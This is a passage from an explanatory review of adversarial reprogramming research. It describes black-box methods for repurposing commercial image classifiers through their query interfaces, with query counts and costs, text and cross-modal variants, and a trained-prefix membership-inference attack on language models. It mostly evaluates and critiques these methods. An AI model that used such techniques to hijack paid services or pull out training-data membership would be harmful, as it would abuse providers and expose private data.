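The finished frame seems to depend heavily on the particular network. *Exploring Adversarial Reprogramming* tested the digit-reading frame made for ResNet-18 on AlexNet, an older image classifier, which labelled almost every digit "jigsaw puzzle". ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, larger networks in the same family as ResNet-18, did much the same. ResNet-18 itself also output "jigsaw puzzle" when given a phone photo of a framed five instead of the original file.

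These trials were informal and used a program that was not trained to survive such changes. Training on several networks at once might produce a more robust one. Still, the results suggest that an attacker probably could not compute a frame on just any open model and have it work on a commercial service.

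## How is this done when only the service's answers are visible?

Customers of a commercial photo service cannot compute the gradient that Elsayed and colleagues used to train their frames. In *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) estimated the gradient from the service's scores instead. Their method, black-box adversarial reprogramming, still puts a frame around a small picture and reads the service's labels by a fixed rule. Using it on medical images cost them less than $24 on each of two commercial services.

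### Estimating a gradient from scores

The attacker starts with a random frame, puts a picture with a known answer inside it and sends the result to the service. The returned scores show how wrong the answer is. This error is the loss, *f*(W), where W again holds the frame's adjustable values. The attacker then changes all the values slightly in a random direction and sends the same picture again. If the loss rises, moving the values in the opposite direction would probably lower it. This is zeroth-order optimisation, which improves a quantity by estimating its gradient from function values alone.

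For one random direction, the estimate is

g_j = d × [f(W + βU_j) − f(W)] / β × U_j

where:

- U_j is the random direction, a list of *d* numbers whose squares add up to 1;
- β is the size of the trial change, which Tsai and colleagues set to 0.01;
- *d* is the number of values in W.

The fraction is the slope of the loss along U_j, and multiplying it by U_j turns that number into a list with one entry per value. On average, slope times direction gives only 1/*d* of the gradient, so the result is multiplied by *d*. The estimate is "one-sided" because it compares W with a change in one direction only. To reduce the noise, the attacker averages the estimates from *q* random directions.

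Suppose a frame had only two values and the loss were 0.700. Moving 0.01 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) raises the loss to 0.705, a slope of 0.5, so the first estimate is 2 × 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8). Moving 0.01 in the direction (0.8, −0.6) leaves the loss at 0.700, so the second estimate is (0, 0). Their average, (0.3, 0.4), is the true gradient. The average is exact here because there are two values and the two directions are perpendicular.

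A real frame has too many values to test one by one. A picture of 200 by 200 pixels inside an image of 299 by 299 leaves a frame with 148,203 values. Measuring the slope for each value separately would take 148,204 queries per picture at every step. In their laboratory work on pictures of this size, Tsai and colleagues instead used 25 random directions, which took 26 queries.

The saving makes the estimate very noisy. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that the expected squared error grows roughly as *d*/*q* times the squared length of the true gradient. Here *d*/*q* is about 5,900, so almost all of each estimate is noise. Training can still make progress because the noise points in a different direction each time and partly cancels out over many steps, while the small correct part accumulates.

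Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count this method among the early successes of zeroth-order optimisation. They note that it adjusts relatively few values when applied to inputs, but would have to adjust vastly more to train a large model's weights. They also warn that using more directions at each step can bring diminishing returns. Tsai and colleagues similarly found that accuracy was low with 15 directions, rose as they added more and then levelled off.

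The size of the trial change matters too. If β is too large, the fraction no longer measures the slope at W. If it is too small, according to the primer, noise in the system can hide the difference between the two losses. Image files could cause this problem. With β at 0.01, a typical value in the frame moves by about 0.00003 on the scale from −1 to 1. An ordinary image file stores 256 levels per colour, about 0.008 apart, so rounding would undo nearly all the changes. Tsai and colleagues do not discuss this. Their algorithm listing omits β, which would make the changes 100 times larger but still smaller than one level.

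### Updating the frame and counting the queries

With the averaged estimate ḡ, the attacker adjusts the frame much as a white-box attacker would:

W_new = W − α × ḡ

The step size α shrinks as training goes on. Tsai and colleagues used batches of 20 pictures per step, and every picture needs one query with the current frame plus one for each changed frame. The total is therefore

queries = iterations × batch size × (q + 1)

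A hundred steps with 25 directions would take 100 × 20 × 26 = 52,000 queries. A white-box attacker sends none.

Tsai and colleagues slightly change the loss used in the 2018 work. They multiply each picture's error by (1 − *h*)², where *h* is the probability the reprogrammed model gives the correct answer. A picture with *h* = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, and one with *h* = 0.5 gets 0.25, so training concentrates on the pictures the model still gets wrong. A second weight keeps large classes from dominating small ones. In laboratory tests, this "focal loss" improved the black-box method's accuracy by 3 to 5 points.

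All of this requires the service to return scores. If it returned only the top label, the estimated slope would nearly always be zero.

### Letting several labels stand for one answer

Elsayed and colleagues used one label per answer, whereas Tsai and colleagues assigned a group of labels to each answer and averaged their scores. If "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" all stand for autism, and a brain scan in its frame gets scores of 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06 for them, the score for autism is 0.16. The attacker computes the average for the "no autism" labels in the same way and takes the answer with the higher average.

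The attacker can group the service's labels at random or by frequency. To group them by frequency, the attacker first sends the new task's pictures without a trained program, then assigns each class the labels that the service returns most often for it. In the laboratory, this improved accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points over random groups. On the commercial services, Tsai and colleagues used random groups to avoid the extra queries.

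### Tests on Clarifai and Microsoft

The main test task was to distinguish people with autism from people without it. The data came from 1,034 people, 503 of them with autism. Each person's data was a picture of a grid showing how closely the activity of different brain regions matched during a scan. The researchers used 930 pictures for training and 104 for testing. A second task was to grade photos of the retina from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease, with 1,500 training and 2,400 test photos.

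Clarifai, an image-recognition company, offered two models for screening uploaded pictures. Its moderation model had five labels: gore, drugs, explicit nudity, suggestive nudity and safe. Its "not safe for work" (NSFW) model had two, safe and unsafe. Microsoft's Custom Vision instead trained a model on labelled pictures that customers uploaded. The researchers used it to train a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign, then reprogrammed that classifier, with six sign labels representing each answer to the new task.

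| Model | New task | Directions (q) | Queries | Accuracy (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai NSFW | Autism | 15 | 12,800 | 64.04 | $14.24 |
| Clarifai NSFW | Autism | 25 | 24,000 | 65.70 | $23.20 |
| Clarifai moderation | Autism | 15 | 11,900 | 65.14 | $13.52 |
| Clarifai moderation | Autism | 25 | 23,800 | 67.32 | $23.04 |
| Clarifai moderation | Retina grading | 15 | 15,200 | 71.03 | $18.24 |
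| Clarifai moderation | Retina grading | 25 | 26,400 | 72.75 | $31.68 |
| Microsoft traffic signs | Autism | 1 | 1,860 | 48.15 | $3.72 |
| Microsoft traffic signs | Autism | 5 | 5,580 | 62.34 | $11.16 |
| Microsoft traffic signs | Autism | 10 | 10,230 | 67.80 | $20.46 |

In the best Microsoft run, which used ten directions, each training picture needed 11 queries. One pass through the 930 training pictures therefore took 10,230 queries and cost $20.46 at $2 per thousand. Because of this cost, the researchers made only one pass, which allowed about 47 updates to the frame in batches of 20 pictures. Tsai and colleagues give the run's accuracy as 67.80% in their table and 69.15% in their text, a difference too small to change any conclusion.

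### How much these tests prove

Always answering "no autism" would be right about 51% of the time, so 67.80% is a modest result. With only 104 test pictures, chance alone could move that figure by about nine points either way. That margin is small enough to rule out pure guessing but too large to rank the better runs against one another. The Microsoft run with one direction did no better than guessing. Even the best program got almost one person in three wrong, which is too inaccurate for diagnosis.

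The retina scores look better but are harder to interpret, because Tsai and colleagues do not report how many test photos fall into each of the five grades. If most photos show healthy eyes, always answering "healthy" could score nearly as well. Tsai and colleagues also report no results for an untrained frame on either service, a comparison that would help because 47 noisy updates are very few for so many values.

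In the Microsoft test, the researchers had trained the traffic-sign model themselves through the service, and could have uploaded the brain scans to train an autism classifier directly. The test shows that the method can work through a commercial interface, but not that an outsider can take over another company's model, which is what would worry a provider. The Clarifai tests are closer to that situation, because Clarifai had built the models for its own purposes and the researchers had only a customer's access.

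The costs in the table cover only the search for a program. Every later use takes another query, which costs $2 per thousand pictures at Microsoft's rate. The user also depends on the provider keeping the same model, because a program made for one network may fail on its replacement. A provider may also withdraw the service. According to Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?*, Microsoft plans to retire Custom Vision and will support existing customers until September 25, 2028.

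### Comparison with other methods in the laboratory

Tsai and colleagues also ran their method on downloaded image networks without using the networks' weights. This let them compare it with white-box reprogramming and with fine-tuning, in which the developer adjusts the network's weights for the new task. The table gives test accuracy in percent for ResNet 50.

| Task | Training from scratch | Fine-tuning | White-box reprogramming | Black-box reprogramming |
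|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autism | 51.55 | 52.88 | 72.99 | 70.33 |
| Retina grading | 73.44 | 76.63 | 80.48 | 79.33 |
| Skin lesions, 7 types | 72.10 | 76.90 | 82.05 | 81.71 |
| Faces, 50 people | 95.90 | 97.67 | 99.29 | 98.32 |

Estimating the gradient reduced accuracy only slightly here, with the black-box programs scoring within three points of the white-box ones on every task and network. But the researchers don't report how many queries these runs used, and researchers can query their own copy of a model as often as they like. The gap might be wider for someone paying per query.

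The comparison with fine-tuning is less convincing. On the autism data, fine-tuning barely beat guessing, while two earlier methods designed for this kind of scan had reached 65.4% and 69.4%, so the scans contained a learnable pattern that the fine-tuned network failed to learn. For every method, the researchers had switched off data augmentation, the usual practice of adding altered copies of training images. A more careful attempt at fine-tuning might have done much better. Reprogramming beat the better of the two specialised methods by less than one percentage point, which is too little to be meaningful with about 1,000 people.

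### BlackVIP makes a new pattern for each picture

Oh, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *BlackVIP*, changed both the gradient estimate and the program. Their estimate is two-sided, comparing a change in one direction with the same change in the opposite direction:

g = [L(φ + cΔ) − L(φ − cΔ)] / 2c × Δ⁻¹

Here L is the loss, φ holds the adjustable values and *c* sets the size of the change. Δ is a list of random numbers, each between 0.5 and 1 or between −1 and −0.5, and Δ⁻¹ is the list of their reciprocals. One estimate takes two queries per picture, however many values φ has.

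Measuring the change on both sides of a point cancels some of the error caused by curvature. For the function *x*² at *x* = 1, the true slope is 2. With a change of 0.1, the one-sided estimate is (1.21 − 1) / 0.1 = 2.1, and the two-sided estimate is (1.21 − 0.81) / 0.2 = 2. The advantage is smaller when most of the error comes from the random choice of direction. Liu and colleagues describe the two approaches as having similar errors in their primer, although Oh and colleagues found the one-sided version inaccurate in practice.

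Oh and colleagues also add momentum to each update, so that it continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. They estimate the gradient at the point where the momentum alone would take φ, which lets them correct a bad move sooner. On satellite photos, this raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.1%.

The bigger difference is what φ controls. Tsai and colleagues adjust the colours of one frame and use it for every picture, whereas BlackVIP adjusts a small network, the Coordinator, that produces a different full-size pattern for each picture. The attacker first runs the picture through a free, already trained network that summarises its contents. The Coordinator's adjustable part turns this summary into a pattern, which the attacker adds to the picture before sending it. The adjustable part has about 9,000 values, compared with 37,000 for the one-frame method in the same tests, so the gradient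 is easier to estimate.

Adapting the pattern to each image helps when the important part is not always in the same place. In one test, each image had the real digit at the edge and a decoy digit in the middle. With 16 training examples per digit and a decoy of equal size, BlackVIP classified 69.1% of the images correctly, compared with 34.0% for the one-frame method.

Across 14 more ordinary test collections, the gain was smaller. The target was CLIP, a public model that classifies a picture by comparing it with written category names. CLIP's accuracy averaged 57.6% without any pattern, 61.4% with the one-frame method and 64.0% with BlackVIP. A white-box method reached 71.1%. The researchers could give CLIP the new category names, so they did not have to turn unrelated labels into answers.

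The researchers ran CLIP on their own equipment. They estimated that 10,000 queries would cost $12 and could roughly double its accuracy, but they based the cost on Clarifai's prices, and Clarifai did not host the model. The full training runs were also much longer. For the satellite photos, the published settings call for 160 training photos, up to 5,000 passes, five repeats of each estimate and two queries per repeat. That makes up to 8 million queries, which would cost up to $9,600 at the same price.

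### A paid test in 2026

In *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on a Clarifai image model with a fixed list of labels. The task was to sort satellite photos into ten types of land, with 16 training photos per type. The one-frame method sorted 68.1% of the 8,100 test photos correctly and cost $48.10, while BlackVIP sorted 72.1% correctly and cost $67.30. Both totals include $9.70 for labelling the test photos.

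This is stronger evidence than the autism results, because guessing among ten types would be right about 10% of the time, the test set was large, and the researchers used a commercial model through its ordinary interface. It shows that on at least one commercial service, a customer can get useful answers to a question the provider's labels do not cover. The result doesn't extend to every paid model, since both methods gave at most a negligible gain on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

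Reprogramming the service may not be worthwhile for the customer. Zhang and colleagues trained a frame for a free network on their own computer, without querying any service, and got 70.6% accuracy. Training a new final layer for that network gave 73.8%, and doing both gave 80.1%. Their own method reached 83.2% for $0.20. It sends each of the 160 training photos to the service once, trains a local network to imitate the answers, and then reprograms that network. This is closer to model extraction than to reprogramming a service, because Clarifai's model is not used after it has answered those 160 queries.

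Zhang and colleagues were promoting an alternative to the older methods, and their paid runs of those methods used tens of thousands of queries, far fewer than BlackVIP's laboratory settings. Longer runs might have scored higher but would have cost more. Someone with a computer and some labelled pictures has reason to reprogram a paid photo service mainly when its model has learned something that free models have not.

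### Evolving a program instead of estimating a gradient

In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) proposed searching for a program by trial and selection. Their tool, BADAAS, divides an image into rectangles and applies a simple change to each, such as brightening it, shifting its colours or distorting it. It records the divisions and changes in a tree, which is a branching list of instructions.

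The search requires no gradients and starts with 32 random trees. The tool applies each tree to a sample of training pictures and measures how strongly the model's scores favour the labels chosen to stand for the right answers, minus a small penalty for complicated trees. It then keeps the best trees, swaps parts between them and makes random changes to form the next generation.

The first test used a handwritten-digit classifier to tell the letters A and B apart, with "4" standing for A and "8" for B. The best tree classified about 96% of 2,000 letters correctly. This is an easy case because a handwritten A already looks a little like a 4 and a B like an 8. Cerreta and Costa report no score for unaltered letters, so it is unclear how much the tree contributed.

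Cerreta and Costa's second target was a public NSFW image classifier from Falcons.ai, which they used to sort photos of faces. Each class had the same number of photos, so guessing would score 50%. Three runs scored 73%, 84% and 86% at separating faces labelled black from faces labelled white. Scores were only 64% to 66% for gender and for whether a person was over 25. In 12 runs of the ethnicity task, every resulting tree made "nsfw" stand for white faces. Cerreta and Costa suspect that the search exploits a bias already in the model. If so, the search may work only for tasks that match such biases.

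Tsai and colleagues reprogrammed commercial services with only a customer's access six years before BADAAS, which Cerreta and Costa present as the first attack of its kind to need no access to training data or weights. The BADAAS experiments also do not clearly meet the black-box standard. The tool decides which rectangles to change using saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the model's score. The cited way of making these maps computes gradients through the network, which a customer of a closed service cannot do. An attacker could perhaps take the maps from a similar open model or change rectangles at random, but Cerreta and Costa tested neither. They also appear to have run the Falcons.ai model on their own computer, and they used no paid service.

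The number of queries is a more basic obstacle. A thousand generations of 32 trees, each tested on 800 pictures, take 25.6 million queries. At a tenth of a cent per query, before any bulk discount, evolving one tree would cost about $25,600, roughly a thousand times the price of the Clarifai and Microsoft programs. So many near-identical queries could also reveal the attacker.

The evolved programs do survive ordinary image processing, because they consist of broad changes in brightness and colour instead of fine patterns. Shifting, blurring, compressing or brightening the altered faces lowered accuracy by about two points at most. The programs are worth studying as a sturdier form, but BADAAS is not a real alternative for attacking a paid service until someone can find such programs without saliency maps and with an affordable number of queries.

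## Can services for text, sound and other data be reprogrammed too?

The programs described so far all work by changing pixel values. A slightly brighter pixel is still a valid pixel, so an attacker can add a pattern to any picture and adjust it in small steps.

An attacker can swap one piece of text for another, but can't change a piece slightly and see whether the result improves. A text classifier splits its input into tokens, which may be words or single letters, and looks up each token's number in a fixed vocabulary. The numbers only identify the tokens. If "who" is number 412 and "city" is number 413, there is no word at 412.3 for a customer to type.

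### Replacing tokens instead of adding a pattern

In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) got around this by replacing every token of the new task with one the victim classifier knows. In one experiment, the victim sorted English questions by the kind of answer they ask for, such as a person or a place. The new task was to tell which of five languages a surname comes from. The label "human" stood for Portuguese, "location" for Scottish and "entity" for Korean.

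The program turned the surname Hong into "sport cremat substance university is off". The classifier labelled this "entity", which stood for Korean, the correct answer. Ferreiro became a string containing "Who" twice, which the classifier labelled "human", the label for Portuguese. The Polish surname Maly became a string containing "world" and "home", and was wrongly identified as Scottish.

The program chooses each replacement by looking at a token and its neighbours:

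h_i = Σ_j θ[j, t_(i+⌊k/2⌋−j)], for j from 0 to k − 1

π_i = softmax(h_i)

where:

- t_i is the token at position i in the new task's text;
- k is the number of tokens the program looks at, which was 5 in the main experiments (the token itself and two on each side);
- θ is a table of adjustable scores, one for each combination of relative position, new-task token and victim token;
- softmax turns the summed scores h_i into probabilities that add up to 1.

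The program then draws the replacement at random according to π_i. For the "o" in Hong, it adds the scores contributed by H, o, n and g, each according to its position. The surnames use 66 different characters and the question classifier's vocabulary has 1,205 tokens, so θ contains 5 × 66 × 1,205 = 397,650 scores.

With k = 1, the program treated a letter the same way wherever it appeared, and accuracy was much lower. A full translation network would be more flexible, but it could take as much computing as a new classifier.

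### Training with and without the weights

With white-box access, the attacker can feed the network a *blend* of tokens during training. The weight of token n in the blend is

g_n = exp((log π_n + r_n)/τ) / Σ_m exp((log π_m + r_m)/τ)

where r_n is a random number and τ is a setting called the temperature. Ignoring the random numbers, two words with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 form a 70/30 blend at a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the first word makes up 99.98% of it. The attacker starts with a high temperature and lowers it, so that the blends end up close to real tokens. Because a blend changes smoothly with θ, the attacker can compute gradients through the network and adjust θ as in ordinary training.

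A customer with black-box access can submit only real tokens. For this case, Neekhara and colleagues used REINFORCE, a method of learning from rewards. The program draws a string of tokens and sends it to the classifier. The reward R is +1 if the returned label stands for the right answer and −1 if it doesn't. The attacker then updates the table:

θ_new = θ + α × R × Σ_i ∇log π_i(s_i)

Here s_i is the token drawn at position i, α is the step size, and the attacker averages the update over a batch of texts. The update makes choices that led to a right answer more likely and the others less likely. The formula uses only the gradient of the attacker's own program.

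This method needs only the label, unlike the black-box image method. With random draws, a small change in θ slightly changes how often the right label comes up, so the average reward changes smoothly even though each answer is just a label.

The researchers also assumed that the attacker knows the victim model's vocabulary. This is probably a mild assumption for an English classifier, since its vocabulary will include most common words. For a film-review classifier with a 10,000-token vocabulary, they let the black-box program use only the 1,000 most frequent tokens.

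### How well the text programs worked

The victims were small networks of three designs. An LSTM reads a text in order while keeping a running summary, a bidirectional LSTM reads it in both directions, and a convolutional network looks for short patterns. The researchers trained them to classify surnames into 18 languages, questions into six types, or film reviews as positive or negative. The table shows percent accuracy on three new tasks, with the range across victims.

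| New task | White-box | Black-box | One-layer classifier trained from scratch | Best full network trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surnames, 5 languages | 97.03–99.66 | 80.96–93.51 | 71.51 | 99.88 |
| Questions, 6 types | 95.23–97.61 | 68.56–94.96 | 83.77 | 98.25 |
| Arabic tweets, positive or negative | 83.50–88.25 | 73.50–84.00 | 74.75 | 88.75 |

The white-box programs performed nearly as well as networks built for the task. The black-box results varied much more, and Neekhara and colleagues found that REINFORCE needed careful tuning. The one-layer classifier is a useful comparison because the program is also a single layer of the same width, so if the classifier does as well on its own, the attacker gains nothing from the victim model. Three of the 15 black-box programs did worse than the classifier.

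The victim model's training also mattered more for some tasks than others. A convolutional network trained on surnames reached 97.61% accuracy when reprogrammed to classify question types, but only 33.45% with random weights. On Arabic tweets, a network trained on film reviews reached 87.00% and one with random weights still reached 84.25%, so the program accounted for most of the accuracy on that task.

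All of these experiments were done in the laboratory, on the researchers' own models. Reprogramming has become less necessary in practice since 2018, because anyone who wants text sorted can ask a chat assistant in plain words. The method still matters for services that return only fixed labels, such as spam or moderation filters.

### Sending text and DNA to an image classifier

An attacker may also want to use an image service for data that are not images. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) did this by giving every token its own small square of coloured pixels. The program arranges these squares in rows to fill a 384 by 384 pixel image, which it sends to the classifier. Training adjusts the colours in each square.

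Squares of 16 by 16 pixels leave room for 576 tokens. Larger squares worked better for short texts, so the researchers set the side of each square to the largest multiple of 16 pixels that still let the longest text in each collection fit. A DNA sequence of 60 bases therefore gets squares of 48 by 48 pixels, in eight rows of eight. The attacker has very few squares to learn because DNA has only four bases.

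Ten ImageNet labels represented each answer, and the answer's score was the highest of their ten scores. A user of the finished program therefore needs only the service's top label. To find the program, however, the researchers assumed white-box access during training.

They tested four image networks on six tasks. The table compares one of them, EfficientNet-B4, with classifiers trained from scratch, again in percent. The counting methods measure only how often words, bases or short runs of them occur.

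| Task | Reprogrammed image network | Best network trained from scratch | Best counting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, positive or negative | 93.47 | 95.94 | 92.93 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 87.26 | 90.02 | 88.52 |
| News, 4 topics | 90.46 | 92.09 | 90.92 |
| Encyclopedia entries, 14 topics | 96.77 | 98.09 | 97.16 |
| DNA splice junctions, 3 classes | 92.04 | 93.26 | 72.24 |
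| DNA wrapped around a histone protein, yes or no | 80.16 | 86.84 | 78.89 |

On the four text tasks, the reprogrammed image network did about as well as counting words, which takes almost no computation. The result on the splice-junction task is more impressive, with reprogramming beating counting by 20 points. The task is to decide whether a stretch of DNA contains a boundary between a part of a gene that the cell keeps and one that it cuts out, and the answer depends on the order of the bases.

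A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, did even better on this task, with 95.31% compared with 93.26% for the best network trained from scratch. The difference is ten of the 490 test sequences, which could be due to chance. On the histone task, the transformer got 82.57%, below the 86.84% of a network trained for that task.

The method can also work when the new task has more possible answers than the victim model has labels. In one test, the researchers used the scores for only ten ImageNet labels and trained a table of weights to convert them into scores for the 14 encyclopedia topics. The transformer reached 98.01% accuracy with ten labels and 96.34% with three, so a service that returns scores isn't necessarily safe just because it has few labels.

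Encoding a 500-token text took 7.9 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while a bidirectional LSTM took 161.5 milliseconds to classify it, so a finished program takes little computing time to use. Neekhara and colleagues did not try the method on a commercial service.

### Feeding sensor readings to a speech model

A sound recording is a long list of numbers, so adding a pattern works much as it does for pictures. In *Voice2Series*, Yang, Tsai and Chen (2021) took a network that recognises short spoken commands and used it to classify time series, such as heartbeats, engine-sensor readings and the movements of worms. They put one or more copies of the series into an otherwise empty recording of about 16,000 values and added a learned signal. They chose several commands at random to stand for each answer.

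Across 30 public collections, the reprogrammed network beat the best earlier result on 13, tied on six and lost on 11, including all three heartbeat collections. Its average accuracy was 89.37%, against 88.02% for the earlier results. Those results came from whichever method was best on each collection, so the comparison is demanding in this respect. Yang and colleagues had first reported matching or beating earlier methods on 22 of 31 tasks, but the figures given here come from a corrected version of the paper.

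Yang and colleagues also report that fine-tuning the same speech network gave an average accuracy of only 57.57%. On one dataset with seven classes it scored 9.52%, which is worse than guessing, so the fine-tuning had probably gone wrong. The average is therefore weak evidence about fine-tuning in general.

The researchers had white-box access to the speech network. *Efficient Black-Box Speaker Verification Model Adaptation with Reprogramming and Backend Learning*, a 2023 paper, instead applies black-box reprogramming to models that check whether a voice belongs to a particular person.

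Much of this research aims to reuse models rather than attack them. The survey *Model Reprogramming* (2022) presents the technique as a way to save resources when data for a new task are scarce. Later work cited in *On the Learnability of Model Reprogramming* (2026) applies it to antibody and protein sequences.

### Finding out what a model was trained on

Attackers can also use reprogramming to extract private information. In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular item, such as a medical record, was in a model's training data. Models tend to be more confident about items they were trained on, but the difference is often too small to be useful. *Repromia* (Huang, Wang and Wang, 2026) trains an addition to the input that widens this difference.

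For language models, the addition is a series of vectors, often around 80, placed before the text. Each vector is a list of numbers like the ones the model converts tokens into. The attacker scores each token of the text by the probability the model assigns it, compared with the rest of the vocabulary, and averages the lowest fifth of the scores. A high average suggests that the text was in the training data. To train the vectors, the attacker needs some texts already known to be in or out of the training data, and about 50 were enough for good results.

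The results depend heavily on the test. On WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia texts, a randomly chosen training text of 128 tokens scored higher than a randomly chosen non-training text about 94% of the time, on average across six models. Guessing would give 50%. But WikiMIA separates the two groups by date, so the vectors may partly reflect the difference between old and new texts. MIMIR, a harder collection, draws both groups from the same sources. On six of its seven sources, the figure was between 49% and 58%. On the seventh, code from GitHub, it reached 74%, but simpler methods did equally well.

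The WikiMIA results are also sensitive to the settings. For one model, Pythia-6.9B, increasing the number of vectors from 80 to 100 lowered the result from 97% to 84%.

Huang and colleagues describe their attacker as having black-box access, but the language-model version of the attack needs more access than an ordinary customer gets. The attacker must submit vectors and see probabilities for the whole vocabulary, while a chat window or text API accepts only tokens and rarely returns all those probabilities. The researchers ran their tests on downloaded open models. They acknowledge that the attack may weaken if a service returns only labels or a few top scores.

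### Comparison by data type

The table shows the best result for each combination. The 2026 satellite-photo test on Clarifai, included for comparison, is the only result from a commercial service. The text result with black-box access comes from the researchers' own network.

| Data | Victim model | New task | Access needed to find the program | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | Clarifai image model | 10 types of land | Black-box, with scores | 72.1% |
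| Text | Surname classifier | 6 question types | Black-box, labels only, with known vocabulary | 94.96% |
| Text | Question classifier | Surnames from 5 languages | White-box | 99.66% |
| Text as pictures | Vision transformer | 14 encyclopedia topics | White-box | 98.01% |
| DNA as pictures | Vision transformer | Splice junctions | White-box | 95.31% |
| Time series | Speech-command network | 30 collections | White-box | 89.37% on average |
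| Text | Open language models | Was this text in the training data? | Vector inputs and full token probabilities | 94% of pairs ranked correctly on WikiMIA, 49–58% on most of MIMIR |

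## When does reprogramming work, and when does it fail?

Researchers have reprogrammed models for photos, text, DNA and sensor readings, but the method also fails on some tasks that look easy. Reprogramming may succeed because the old and new tasks share features. For example, a network that has learned to detect edges in photos might reuse that ability on handwritten digits. Elsayed and colleagues tested this idea in 2018 by scrambling the digits, and also tried networks that had never been trained.

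### Shuffled digits and untrained networks

The researchers scrambled the digits by rearranging every image's pixels in the same random order, which destroys all strokes and edges. They then trained a new program for each network. In a separate test, they gave the same six network designs random weights and tried to reprogram them for normal digits. The table shows percent accuracy on new digits.

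| Network | Trained, normal digits | Trained, shuffled digits | Untrained, normal digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.53 | 97.09 | 45.39 |
| Inception V4 | 96.46 | 97.15 | 18.61 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 97.44 | 96.83 | 11.35 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.34 | 96.91 | 10.32 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.64 | 96.78 | 17.56 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 94.96 | 97.17 | 93.25 |

Four of the six trained networks did slightly better on shuffled digits than on normal ones, so visual features shared by digits and photos can't explain why reprogramming works on this task. The test is fairly easy, though, because a fixed shuffle removes no information. A pixel that is usually bright in a seven is just as bright in its new place.

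Shared features may still help on harder tasks. Li and colleagues found that, for photos of birds and trucks, an ImageNet network's scores already contained most of the useful information. The 2025 survey *Neural Network Reprogrammability* defines reprogrammability partly by whether the new task fits into the features the model has learned.

The results for untrained networks are harder to explain. Five of these networks did badly, which suggests that training matters, but the 93% for the untrained ResNet V2 50 shows that it is not strictly necessary. Even a random network computes many different functions that a program might exploit. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the five did badly because random weights are often badly scaled, but they could not tell whether good programs for these networks did not exist or the search had failed to find them.

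### Do the pictures agree on how to change the frame?

In *Why Adversarial Reprogramming Works, When It Fails*, Zheng, Feng and colleagues (2021) expected that a small network that read handwritten Chinese digits would be easy to reprogram for Arabic ones. It reached only 19% accuracy, while networks trained on ImageNet photos reached about 90% on the same task.

Their explanation starts from an empty frame, with all its values at zero. Let L(δ) be the average loss over the training pictures when the frame holds the values δ. Each picture has its own gradient for the frame values, and averaging these over all the pictures gives a list *g*. For small changes to the frame,

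L(δ) ≈ L(0) + δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δ_d g_d

where *d* is the number of values in the frame. Each δ must lie between −1 and 1. The best choice under this approximation is −1 wherever *g* is positive and 1 wherever it is negative, which gives

L(δ) ≈ L(0) − (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|)

A larger frame should help because it adds more terms to the sum, but a frame value contributes only if moving it in the same direction helps most of the pictures. If raising the value helps half the pictures and hurts the other half equally, its average gradient is zero.

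Zheng and colleagues measure this agreement with gradient alignment, which is |g₁| + … + |g_d| divided by the average of the same sum for the individual pictures. For two pictures with gradients (2, 1) and (2, −1), the average gradient is (2, 0) and the alignment is 2/3. The alignment reaches 1 when no two pictures have gradients with opposite signs in the same coordinate. Perpendicular gradients are not enough, although Zheng and colleagues suggest they are, because (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular and give an alignment of only 1/2.

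### Testing the alignment account

The researchers tested reprogramming on 14 combinations of network, original training and new task. They used 5,000 pictures to train each program and 1,000 to test it. The table gives ranges across the networks, in percent, and omits one of the two CIFAR-10 runs.

| Original training | New task | Accuracy | Alignment before training the frame | Alignment after |
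|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photos | Chinese digits | 97.2–98.1 | 18.4–19.3 | 19.4–21.1 |
| ImageNet photos | Arabic digits | 90.1–90.6 | 17.5–29.0 | 18.8–20.3 |
| ImageNet photos | CIFAR-10 photos | 46.0 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| Arabic digits | Chinese digits | 45.3–49.1 | 14.5–16.4 | 9.1–13.6 |
| Chinese digits | Arabic digits | 19.1–21.8 | 92.1–92.8 | 4.8–5.3 |
| None (random weights) | Arabic or Chinese digits | 9.0–28.7 | 4.0–6.9 | 3.4–6.4 |

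Reprogramming was no easier when the tasks were similar. Accuracy with an empty frame didn't predict success either. The combination that later reached 98.1% started at only 5.3%.

Alignment after training the frame had a correlation of 0.98 with accuracy. Alignment before training had no significant correlation with accuracy, mainly because the two networks trained on Chinese digits started with alignment above 90% and still failed. This is probably because a network often gives nearly all unframed pictures the same label. Alignment can then be high because one change moves all the pictures together, but that change doesn't separate one digit from another. Linear models have the same limitation, including the approximation behind the alignment account.

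Englert and Lazić object that the correlation after training is unsurprising and that it is unclear how anyone could use it to predict success. An attacker has to train the program before measuring the alignment, and could measure the program's accuracy at that point instead.

The results gave stronger support to the predicted effect of size. When Zheng and colleagues confined the program to a 64 by 64 pixel area, AlexNet classified 76.5% of Arabic digits correctly, compared with 90.1% for the full 224 by 224 area. EfficientNet's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 90.6% with the larger area. The researchers still consider size much less important than alignment, since small programs often worked reasonably well.

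The researchers conclude that reprogramming works best when a large network has been trained on a large, varied dataset and the new task is simple. They suggest that even a large network learns a simple function from simple data, with some layers contributing little. The experiments fit this view but cannot isolate the cause, because the ImageNet networks also had more labels than the digit networks (1,000 versus ten). The researchers acknowledge that they did not establish how the number of labels affects the result.

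### A theorem about random networks

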